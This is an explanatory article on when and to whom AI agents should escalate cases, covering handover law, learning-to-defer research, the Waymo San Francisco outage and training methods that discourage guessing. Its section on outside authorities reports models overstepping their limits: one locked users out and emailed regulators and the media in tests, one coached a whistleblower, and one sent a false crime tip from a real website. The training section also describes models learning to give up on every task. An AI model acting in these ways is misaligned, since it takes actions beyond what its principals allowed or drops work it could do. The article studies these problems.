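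Under the proposed rule, customers could reach a person in a single step, such as pressing 0. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe. A business that offered no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule unless it could show otherwise. Fines would range from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for repeat offenders, on top of restitution to customers. One pharmacy customer, commenting anonymously on the city's website, had spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system to leave a message about a prescription, and wanted only a voicemail inbox.

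California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to keep the bots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, but this count will not include users who needed a referral and didn't get one. The act excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the pharmacy assistant.

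The EU's AI Act gives the task to a human overseer. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only manages refills would probably fall outside both groups.

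Under Article 14, the overseer has to spot a case the system can't frame and step in. The system itself is not required to hand the case over. Whether the overseer spots the problem depends on what they can see. A pharmacist who saw only the log entry "prescription cancelled, patient deceased" would have little reason to intervene.

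## Whom should an agent escalate to?

AB 1609 and the EU's AI Act put a person at the other end of a handover, but they say little about which person. A handover helps only if the recipient passes five tests:

1. They can understand the case.
2. They are entitled to decide it.
3. The agent can reach them in time.
4. They have no stake in the outcome.
5. They are allowed to see the information.

The table applies the tests to six possible recipients of the morphine message. The entries are rough judgements, and privacy law varies between countries.

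| Recipient | Understands | May decide | Reachable in time | No stake | May see the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer (user) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| The service desk (operator's staff) | Partly | Partly | In opening hours | Not entirely | Yes |
| The pharmacist (domain specialist) | Yes | Yes | In opening hours | Mostly | Yes |
| A stronger model | Probably | No | Yes | Depends on who runs it | If the pharmacy's privacy terms allow |
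| An ambulance service | Partly | Only in an emergency | Yes | Yes | What the emergency requires |
| The police or a drug regulator | Partly | Only on breaches of the law | Rarely | Mostly | With legal grounds |

The pharmacist is the best choice here, but not in every case. Only the customer knows which white pill they meant, so the assistant should ask them. Asking is much less useful with the customer who finished the box of sleeping tablets. They want the refill and may be too drowsy to judge, so they will probably say yes if asked whether they still want it.

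The service desk can close an account or correct an address, but it can't give clinical advice. It is also a poor judge of complaints about the pharmacy, especially if its manager has a containment target. A pharmacist has the same problem when a customer writes that the last box held the wrong tablets, because the pharmacist on duty may have packed it. Martha's Rule deals with this by requiring a reviewer who isn't directly responsible for the patient.

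A stronger model might understand all of these messages, but it can't approve an early refill unless someone has given it that authority. An ambulance service is the right choice for a possible overdose, but it can't help with the white pill. The police can investigate a forged prescription, but they won't decide whether the pharmacy should fill it this afternoon.

If no one passes all five tests, the agent may need to escalate to two people. A second pharmacist could work out how the wrong tablets got into the box, and the owner could then decide on compensation.

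### Choosing among several experts

The theory of learning to defer assumes that most of these tests are already met. It treats every expert as available and entitled to answer, then compares how often they are right and what they cost. With one expert, the model needs a single "defer" label. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each expert a separate label. A pharmacy assistant with three actions and two experts would therefore calculate five scores and choose the action or expert with the highest.

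They suggest a cost for each expert that combines errors with a fee:

cost = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here α is the weight on that expert's mistakes and β is the fee for asking. If the expert is right with probability q, the average cost is α × (1 − q) + β.

Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1, whoever makes it. Each question to a technician adds a loss of 0.05 and each question to a pharmacist adds 0.25, which matches the earlier assumption that a mistake is four times as bad as asking the pharmacist.

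| Case | Chance of being right (assistant, technician, pharmacist) | Assistant acts | Ask technician | Ask pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refill | 98%, 99%, 99% | **0.02** | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| White pill | 55%, 85%, 95% | 0.45 | **0.20** | 0.30 |
| Possible clash between two drugs | 55%, 60%, 95% | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.30** |

The technician gets the white pill because the pharmacist's extra reliability isn't worth the higher fee for that question. It is worth the fee for the possible clash, so the pharmacist gets that one.

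Mao and colleagues prove that a model trained close to the optimum of their surrogate loss also makes nearly the best deferral decisions available to it. Their guarantee, unlike some earlier ones, covers limited families of models, with a correction for what the family can't represent. It weakens as experts are added, because the bound on how far the decisions can fall short of the best grows in proportion to the number of experts plus one.

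If nobody charges a fee, the rule is to choose whichever of the experts and the model is most likely to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) derives this rule and shows that an error about one expert can distort the estimates for the others. For the white pill, a perfectly trained network would put 30.4% of its weight on the technician, 33.9% on the pharmacist and 35.7% on the possible answers. Dividing 33.9 by 35.7 gives 95%, the pharmacist's true chance of being right. But if the technician's share is five points too high and the answers' share five points too low, the same calculation gives the pharmacist 110%. Making a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert prevents this in theory, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs in practice.

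They also consider asking several experts at once. This makes sense when the main drawback of a handover is the loss of automation, since messaging a second expert adds little to that loss, but it makes less sense when each expert charges a consulting fee.

### Matching the expert to the remaining options

Most of these methods need many answers from each expert, and the system may need retraining when an expert joins or leaves. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids the retraining with conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a list of plausible labels. The method uses cases with known answers to set a cutoff so that the list contains the right label, say, 95% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over cases like those used to set the cutoff.

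If only one label remains on the list, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks the expert who has been most accurate at telling the remaining labels apart. For the white pill, it could choose a technician who rarely confuses blood pressure and thyroid tablets over a pharmacist with a better overall record. Longer lists favour generalists, because the system then uses more of each expert's record.

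Bary and colleagues tested this on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with nine simulated experts who were right between 14% and 80% of the time. The system was right on 90% to 91% of images, depending on the network, and handed over 32% to 39% of them. The networks alone were right on 81% to 84%, and the best expert on 81%. The method used 840 answers from each expert, while the trained alternatives used 8,000.

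On pictures of everyday objects, the best trained method was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate on average than the conformal method, but it handed over every image, while the conformal method handed over about half to two thirds. The conformal method's main weakness is that it treats an expert as equally good on all cases with the same label, so it can't account for a doctor struggling with one unusual form of a disease.

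### Experts who tire, and experts nobody has met

An expert's reliability can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the cancer-free cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

The paper's method gives the deferral rule the expert's recent results, so that the system can keep more cases when the expert is doing badly. The researchers tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as it had for three real people labelling images. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

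Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session. Withholding the recent results reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, though those results mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. The system sees results only for the cases it hands over, so if it stops asking a tired expert, it may not find out that they have recovered. The researchers suggest an occasional handover to check. They haven't tested the method with working clinicians, and they leave a version for several experts to later work.

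A locum pharmacist on a first shift has no history with the system. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small sample of that person's decisions. This relies on the newcomer resembling the experts in the training data, which is plausible for people with the same professional training.

### When the case has no known kind

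All these methods rank experts by their results on known kinds of case. If the assistant labels the morphine message "cancel", the top-ranked expert will be whoever handles cancellations best, perhaps a clerk who never makes a mistake with the form.

The conformal method might not send the case to anyone. At 94%, "cancel" could easily be the only label left on the list, and the system would accept it. An empty list would be a better warning, and under one of the scoring rules that Bary and colleagues tested, it sends the case to the expert with the best overall accuracy. But the list is empty only when no label scores well enough, so the high score for "cancel" would keep it from being empty here.

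Such a case may first need a generalist who can reclassify it. A pharmacist reading the morphine message would see a strong opioid to collect, a bereaved person who may need help and a record to close. Each is a familiar problem that can go to someone suited to handle it. The generalist must be free to ignore the assistant's labels and send different parts of the case to different people, but doesn't have to be the best at handling any of them.

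None of these papers tests that arrangement. The best precedent is the emergency department, where a triage nurse sees patients before anyone knows which specialist they need. The extra step takes time, so the pharmacy wouldn't want it for the white pill.

### A stronger model as the recipient

An agent can escalate to a larger model, which is available at any hour and costs less than a human expert such as a pharmacist. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model handles each step by default, and a larger one takes the step if the small model is too uncertain about its chosen action. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it has just written, worked best as the measure of uncertainty. The larger model reasons from scratch, so it doesn't start from the smaller one's mistaken account of the situation.

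They tested the agent on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere else. They set the threshold so that the larger model would take about five steps per task, or roughly 15% of all steps.

| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with random steps handed to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
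| Qwen3-80B, with uncertain steps handed to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The combination matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost, and its slight lead is within the margin of error. However, handing over random steps produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from consulting a stronger model now and then, and less from choosing the right moment.

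The handovers also tended to come late, because the small model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on. In a simpler grid puzzle, the combination completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 93.0% for random handovers and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

*ReDAct* shows that a larger model can be a worse recipient. In a version of the puzzle where the agent saw only part of the grid, Qwen3-80B completed 63.0% of tasks, while two larger Qwen models completed 20% and 22%. GPT-5.2 completed 86.5%. *ReDAct* doesn't directly measure whether the larger model shares the smaller one's blind spots.

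Shaikh's programming experiment, which paired a small and a larger version of the same model, gives better evidence of overlap. The larger version failed on about 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed (44%), but on only about 6 of the 160 that the small one solved (4%). If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on only about 18 tasks. The larger model is therefore much less reliable on the cases it would receive than its overall score suggests. Some of the overlap must reflect hard tasks, so the figures don't prove that the two models misunderstand things in the same way.

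Bary and colleagues cite research finding that people and AI tend to make unrelated errors, which is a reason to prefer escalating to a person. A model from another developer might also help, though different developers train their models on much of the same text.

A larger model would help with the morphine message only if the small model's confidence in "cancel" was low enough to trigger escalation, and if the pharmacy allowed the larger model to reject all three actions.

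### Contacting an outside authority

Sometimes everyone inside the organisation has a stake in the outcome. If an agent finds its employer falsifying safety records, escalating to the manager who ordered the falsification is unlikely to help.

Models have contacted outsiders in tests where users were committing serious wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that when Opus 4 had command-line access and instructions to act boldly or take initiative, it often locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. In one example, it reported falsified drug trial data to regulators. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

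A ban on sending such emails might not be enough. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models that pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, and in one, a model coached a human whistleblower. A rule about outside contact therefore also has to cover an agent that persuades an employee to make the contact.

A report from a model may mean little to the person who receives it. In one incident, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later.

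Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. One was a false crime tip, which a spam filter caught. Claude had no actual crime to report, so the tip doesn't show how models behave when they discover one. But police who receive many false tips from software may start to ignore the true ones, and the same filter could have blocked a genuine warning.

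OpenAI said in a 2025 post on helping users in crisis that when someone appears to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. They can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. At that time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

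OpenAI was also considering letting users choose a trusted person whom ChatGPT could contact in severe cases. Choosing the contact in advance largely settles whether that person may see the information, but they may not know what to do. A contact who is part of the problem would also fail the test of having no stake.

### Should an agent report on its own?

The best argument for letting an agent report to someone other than its operator is that the agent may be the only uninvolved witness. As companies automate more of their work, fewer employees will see records that reveal fraud, and a rule that the agent may tell only its operator protects a dishonest operator. Many professionals have a duty to report certain dangers even when their employer objects. If the danger is immediate, people can also die while the agent waits for permission.

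The main argument against letting agents report crimes is that they would accuse many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations reveal a serious crime. An agent that detects all 100, and wrongly reports only one in a thousand of the others, would send about 1,000 false reports. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* argues that such errors endanger living people, and that the harm would fall on those who think differently or whose curiosity looks suspicious to a model.

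Agents are also easy to deceive. Someone could plant forged documents to make an agent report a rival, and the agent usually can't visit the office or question a colleague to check them. Evidence of wrongdoing may also be fictional because it is part of a test, and a model that confuses tests with reality may report invented wrongdoing or ignore real wrongdoing.

Anthropic's constitution partly accepts both arguments. It says that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could be right in principle, once the model has exhausted other options. For now, though, it tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude may use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so.

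That is the better policy at present, provided such a channel exists and doesn't lead back to the person under suspicion. A pharmacy chain could send reports about a branch to a compliance officer elsewhere, or to an independent reviewer who can contact the regulator. A person would then check the evidence before anyone was accused. If the company's owners are responsible for the wrongdoing and have set up no independent channel, this policy doesn't help.

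### What a good handover message contains

Even the right recipient can make the wrong decision if the message is poor. SBAR is a good starting point, but an agent's message also has to guard against the agent's own misreading and explain what its software has already done. It should contain:

- the decision or help needed, and by when
- the customer's own words, separate from any summary
- the relevant facts from the record, and what the agent doesn't know
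- the reason the agent stopped, in plain words
- everything the agent has done so far, including what it told the customer
- how to reach the customer
- what will happen if nobody responds

For the customer who finished the sleeping tablets, the assistant might send the pharmacist this:

> Please phone this customer now. They may have taken an overdose. At 9:04 they wrote, "Refill my sleeping tablets, I finished the box last night." We supplied a month's worth three days ago. I don't know how many they took or whether they are alone. I have not refilled the prescription. I gave them the emergency number and asked how they feel, but they haven't replied. Their phone number and address are on the record. If nobody accepts this by 9:07, I will alert the duty manager.

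The quotation lets the pharmacist disagree with the assistant's interpretation. The assistant should include a recommendation only if it has grounds for one, as it does here for "phone now".

The message should also suit the recipient. An ambulance service needs the address and the drug first, and does not need the customer's refill history. A stronger model needs the original conversation and explicit permission to reject every listed action. An outside authority needs to know that software wrote the report, who checked it and whom to contact with questions.

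## What happens when the people called on cannot keep up?

A clear message to the right person is of little use if that person has hundreds of others to answer first. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city.

### The San Francisco power cut

Traffic lights across the affected area went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that is unsure can ask a remote worker to confirm that it may go; the worker gives advice but does not steer. Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Now the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and the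 waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon but caused the cars no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

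The delays also affected emergency services. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

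Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause, though he calls this speculation. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who answered requests in order of arrival could have cleared a car to move while another was still in its way.

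Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. The company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Later that month, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose this.

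California tightened its rules in April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, from July, companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They must report "immobilizations" and say whether several cars stopped at once. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes while waiting for an answer and then drives on doesn't count, so the reports would have left out more than 96% of December's stops.

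The California Public Utilities Commission has done less about the outage so far. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area in August, after staff had asked Waymo for its procedures during disruptions. Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from the next month, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design, but has no section on the outage.

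### How one event fills a queue

A company can staff its escalation desk cheaply if its agents get stuck at different times. Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant in each of its 800 branches, and each assistant has a 1% chance of escalating a message in any given minute. Together they send eight requests a minute on average, and if they escalate independently, they send more than 16 in fewer than one minute in 200. Ten operators who each clear one request a minute can keep up.

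Then the news reports that a common blood pressure tablet may be contaminated. Customers of every branch start asking about it, and none of the assistants can answer them by refilling, cancelling or explaining a prescription. The chance of an escalation each minute rises to 5% at all 800 branches at once, producing 40 requests a minute. The operators clear ten a minute, so the queue grows by 30. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour, twice the limit that California's AB 1609 sets for connecting a caller.

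The queue also outlasts the event. If requests drop back to eight a minute, the operators can handle only two extra a minute, so they need two and a half hours to clear the 300 waiting. A similar backlog may explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended service, although the streets were also jammed by then. To avoid any queue, the chain would need 40 operators, about 32 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

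Each minute of delay in noticing the surge adds 30 requests, which take the whole team three minutes to handle. This supports Koopman's argument for suspending service at the first sign of trouble, and makes Waymo's new alert one of its more useful changes.

### What to do with the cases that are waiting

Taking a safe action while waiting makes the delay less harmful, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Smith asks whether a Waymo car that needs help keeps moving safely or gets out of the way, as a human driver would, or pauses in a lane of traffic. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. In December, some of Waymo's cars waited at the junctions instead. The pharmacy assistant could hold back the suspect tablets and tell the customer when someone will reply. That would be safe for most people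 for an hour or so, but not for someone who has taken the tablets and feels faint.

Ranking by urgency would help that customer. If two of the 40 requests each minute are urgent, two operators can take them immediately. The other eight handle the rest, and the wait for a new request that isn't urgent rises from 30 minutes to about 38. This is worthwhile if the assistant can tell which messages are urgent. ChatGPT Health's poor results on undramatic emergencies suggest that the assistant will sometimes put urgent requests at the back of the long queue.

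Giving one answer to all similar cases saves the most work. If 35 of the 40 requests each minute concern the contaminated tablets, a pharmacist can write a single reply for all of them. Only five requests a minute then need an operator, and most of the backlog clears at once. Waymo does much the same when it marks blackout regions.

A shared answer can also be wrong for some of the people who receive it. In the first ten minutes, 350 customers ask about the tablets. If 2% of those messages only look like the others, seven people get the wrong advice. One may already have symptoms, and another may take a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Junctions with dark traffic signals can differ too. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop would have applied the wrong rule.

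The pharmacist should therefore state when the reply applies, for example only when the customer has no symptoms and has another supply, and the assistant should check those conditions each time. The reply should also expire, so that the assistant doesn't send it during a later, different recall. A prepared answer also doesn't help with a new kind of event. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

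### Deferral with a limited staff

Most methods of learning to defer consider each case separately. If one pharmacist is more reliable than everyone else, they send her everything. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of cases together:

1. A classifier estimates how likely its own answer is to be right on each case.
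2. Another model estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. It covers the whole team, so it can learn from records in which only one expert answered each case.
3. A program searches for the assignment with the most expected right answers, given how many cases each person can take.

Suppose two pharmacists, Ana and Ben, have time for one message each.

| Message | Assistant | Ana | Ben |
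|---|---|---|---|
| White pill | 55% | 95% | 90% |
| Possible clash between two drugs | 55% | 95% | 60% |

If the white pill arrives first and goes to the most reliable person, Ana takes it and Ben gets the clash, for an expected 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 right answers. Assigning both together gives the white pill to Ben and the clash to Ana, which raises the expected total to 1.85.

Alves and colleagues tested the method with teams of nine simulated analysts, who reviewed bank account applications that a model had flagged as possible fraud. The method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. But it can't start until the whole batch and every analyst's capacity are known, so it suits a day's fraud alerts better than a sudden surge.

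They also argue against the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag recommend. If the experts are off sick or overloaded, a jointly trained classifier has to decide the cases that its training neglected.

Later work has built these limits into training. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, control how work is shared among the experts while the system learns, and allow for missing expert answers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model the queue of posts awaiting review. Their algorithm chooses which posts human moderators should review and in what order, weighing the harm a post might do without review against the delay that reviewing it causes for other posts.

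None of this protects a case that the model misunderstands. When people's time is short, these systems reserve it for the cases where a person seems to improve accuracy most. For the white pill, a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time adds 40 percentage points. For the morphine message, the assistant is 94% sure of "cancel", so she seems to add only one point, and the message is among the first that the system stops sending her.

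### When people stop paying attention

People who get too many alerts start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a 2024 review of hospital software that warns of drug interactions, Felisberto and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 90% of the warnings. Many of those warnings were probably irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible. But the number of alerts seems to matter too. In a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. Willison's "confirmation fatigue" among users of Claude Code may be the same effect.

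Alarm fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more cautious threshold. At the pharmacy owner's higher threshold, the pharmacist gets 17 of the 20 messages that need her instead of 12, but she has to read 200 messages a day instead of 50. If she recognises 95% of the real problems when she reads 50 messages, she catches about 11 of the 12. With 200, she has to recognise at least 67% of the 17 to catch as many as before. If she recognises a smaller share than that, the higher threshold makes customers less safe.

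A person can also give a wrong answer to a good question. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that a worker in Michigan answered "No". The car acted on that answer and drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The next month, Waymo told Senator Markey's office that its cars can reject such advice.

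### Does the reviewer adopt the agent's framing?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right on 82% of the scans when the suggestion was right and on 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI made diagnoses with advice from a language model. Those who got sound advice scored 85% on average, and those who got wrong advice on half the cases scored 73%.

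Explaining a model's predictions may not help people much either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from 73%. Adding an explanation to each prediction recovered about two points, which could have been due to chance.

A study of emergency departments by Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) comes closer to testing wrong framings than these experiments, which test wrong answers. They examined about 108,000 visits by US veterans with heart failure who came in short of breath, which can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. When the triage note, written before the doctor saw the patient, mentioned heart failure, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot. Only 13% of all the patients had such a test. Clots eventually turned up about equally often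 whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. Although the note was true, it narrowed what the doctors looked for. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

A pharmacist who receives the morphine message under the heading "Cancel prescription?" would probably be more likely to adopt that framing than if she had read the customer's words first. Showing the case before the suggestion is an obvious remedy, but it can also make people less likely to accept correct suggestions. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record their own opinion before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

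Reading each message with fresh eyes also takes time. If it takes two minutes instead of one, the ten operators clear five requests a minute, and the queue about the contaminated tablets grows by 35 a minute instead of 30. The chain could keep quick yes-or-no questions for routine approvals. When the assistant finds a message strange, it could pass the message on without a recommendation. The assistant finds nothing strange about the morphine message, so the customer's own words should also appear above every yes-or-no question. The morphine customer's words take about five seconds to read.

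## How can escalation be trained without making agents defer too much?

An escalation desk copes better when agents settle the cases they can and hand over only the rest. Training could teach agents to tell which cases are which, but the usual training teaches them not to hand over anything.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A guess with a 3% chance of being right therefore scores 0.03 on average, while stopping to ask scores 0.

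Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model taught to admit ignorance would rank below an equally knowledgeable model that guessed.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on solvable mathematics problems with the usual scoring. One of the models replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards.

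The incentive to guess also grows when a task is going badly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model that learned to play Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers squares on a grid without hitting a mine. The model earned a reward only for clearing the whole board, and it hit mines much more often late in the game. With few turns left, a risky move still had some chance of earning the reward, while a safe move often had none.

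### A reward for stopping

One remedy is to give a fallback, such as asking or undoing changes, a score between the other two. Success earns 1, a fallback earns c and an error earns 0. Since an attempt with probability p of success earns p on average, falling back pays whenever

p < c

This is the basic escalation threshold again, with c in place of 1 − c_l/c_w, so c should be 0.75 if a mistake is four times as bad as asking.

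Other researchers score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model does best to answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult. It makes the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, from 1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. This increases the difference in reward between the better choice and the worse one, but abstaining and attempting still break even at a 50% success rate. A company that considers mistakes worse than this scoring implies would still need a higher threshold.

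The rule p < c suits an agent that has finished training, but it can keep one that is still learning from improving. Suppose a model solves 20% of its tasks today and could solve 90% after more practice. If c is 0.4, falling back earns twice as much reward on average as trying. A model that learns to fall back every time gets no more practice, so it never reaches 90%.

### How a model learns to give up on everything

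*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* shows this happening in a maze. A small neural network could head for a goal, which counted as success, or take a clear passage to a safe square, which counted as a fallback. The goal was always reachable within the limit of 50 steps. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counted as an error.

With c at 0.4, two widely used training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, trained the network to always go to the safe square within a few rounds. The researchers then varied c for RLOO. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded some of the time but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it stopped pursuing the goal completely. Rewarding the network for varying its actions did not fix the problem.

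The network stays stuck because of how training changes it. Each round adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises the expected score, and the gradient determines how large the adjustment is. If p_S is the probability of success and p_F the probability of a fallback, the ordinary objective is

p_S + c × p_F

The pull towards success is proportional to p_S, the chance of success, so when p_S falls from 20% to 0.1%, the pull becomes 200 times weaker. The paper proves that the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a network that almost always falls back gets almost no training signal to try again.

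### A logarithmic objective

The paper's method, GracefulRL, replaces the ordinary objective with

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

where p_E is the probability of an error. The first term concerns success alone. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so a model that never succeeds gets an infinitely bad score, however safely it behaves.

This also keeps rare successes valuable. When c is 0.4, doubling the chance of success adds 0.42 to the first term, whether the chance rises from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. If the extra successes replace fallbacks, the ordinary objective rises by only 0.006 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

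The second term depends on the chance of avoiding an error, whether by succeeding or by falling back. It trains a model that fails constantly to start falling back. The weight c balances the terms. At c = 0, only success counts, and as c approaches 1, avoiding errors is nearly all that counts.

In practice, the method takes a batch of attempts at the same task and divides a fixed amount of credit, 1 − c, among the successes and another amount, c, among all the attempts that avoided an error (ignoring a small smoothing constant). A single success in 64 attempts gets all of the first amount, which would otherwise be split among, say, 32 successes. Under the ordinary reward, one success would count for 1/32 as much as 32 successes combined.

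The method can't reward a success that never appears in the batch. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a batch of 64 has a 6% chance of containing one. The proof that the gradient survives applies to exact probabilities, not to estimates from batches. This mattered in the maze at c = 0.8, where training with 16 or 32 attempts per batch still ended in a network that always fell back, while training with 64 kept some success.

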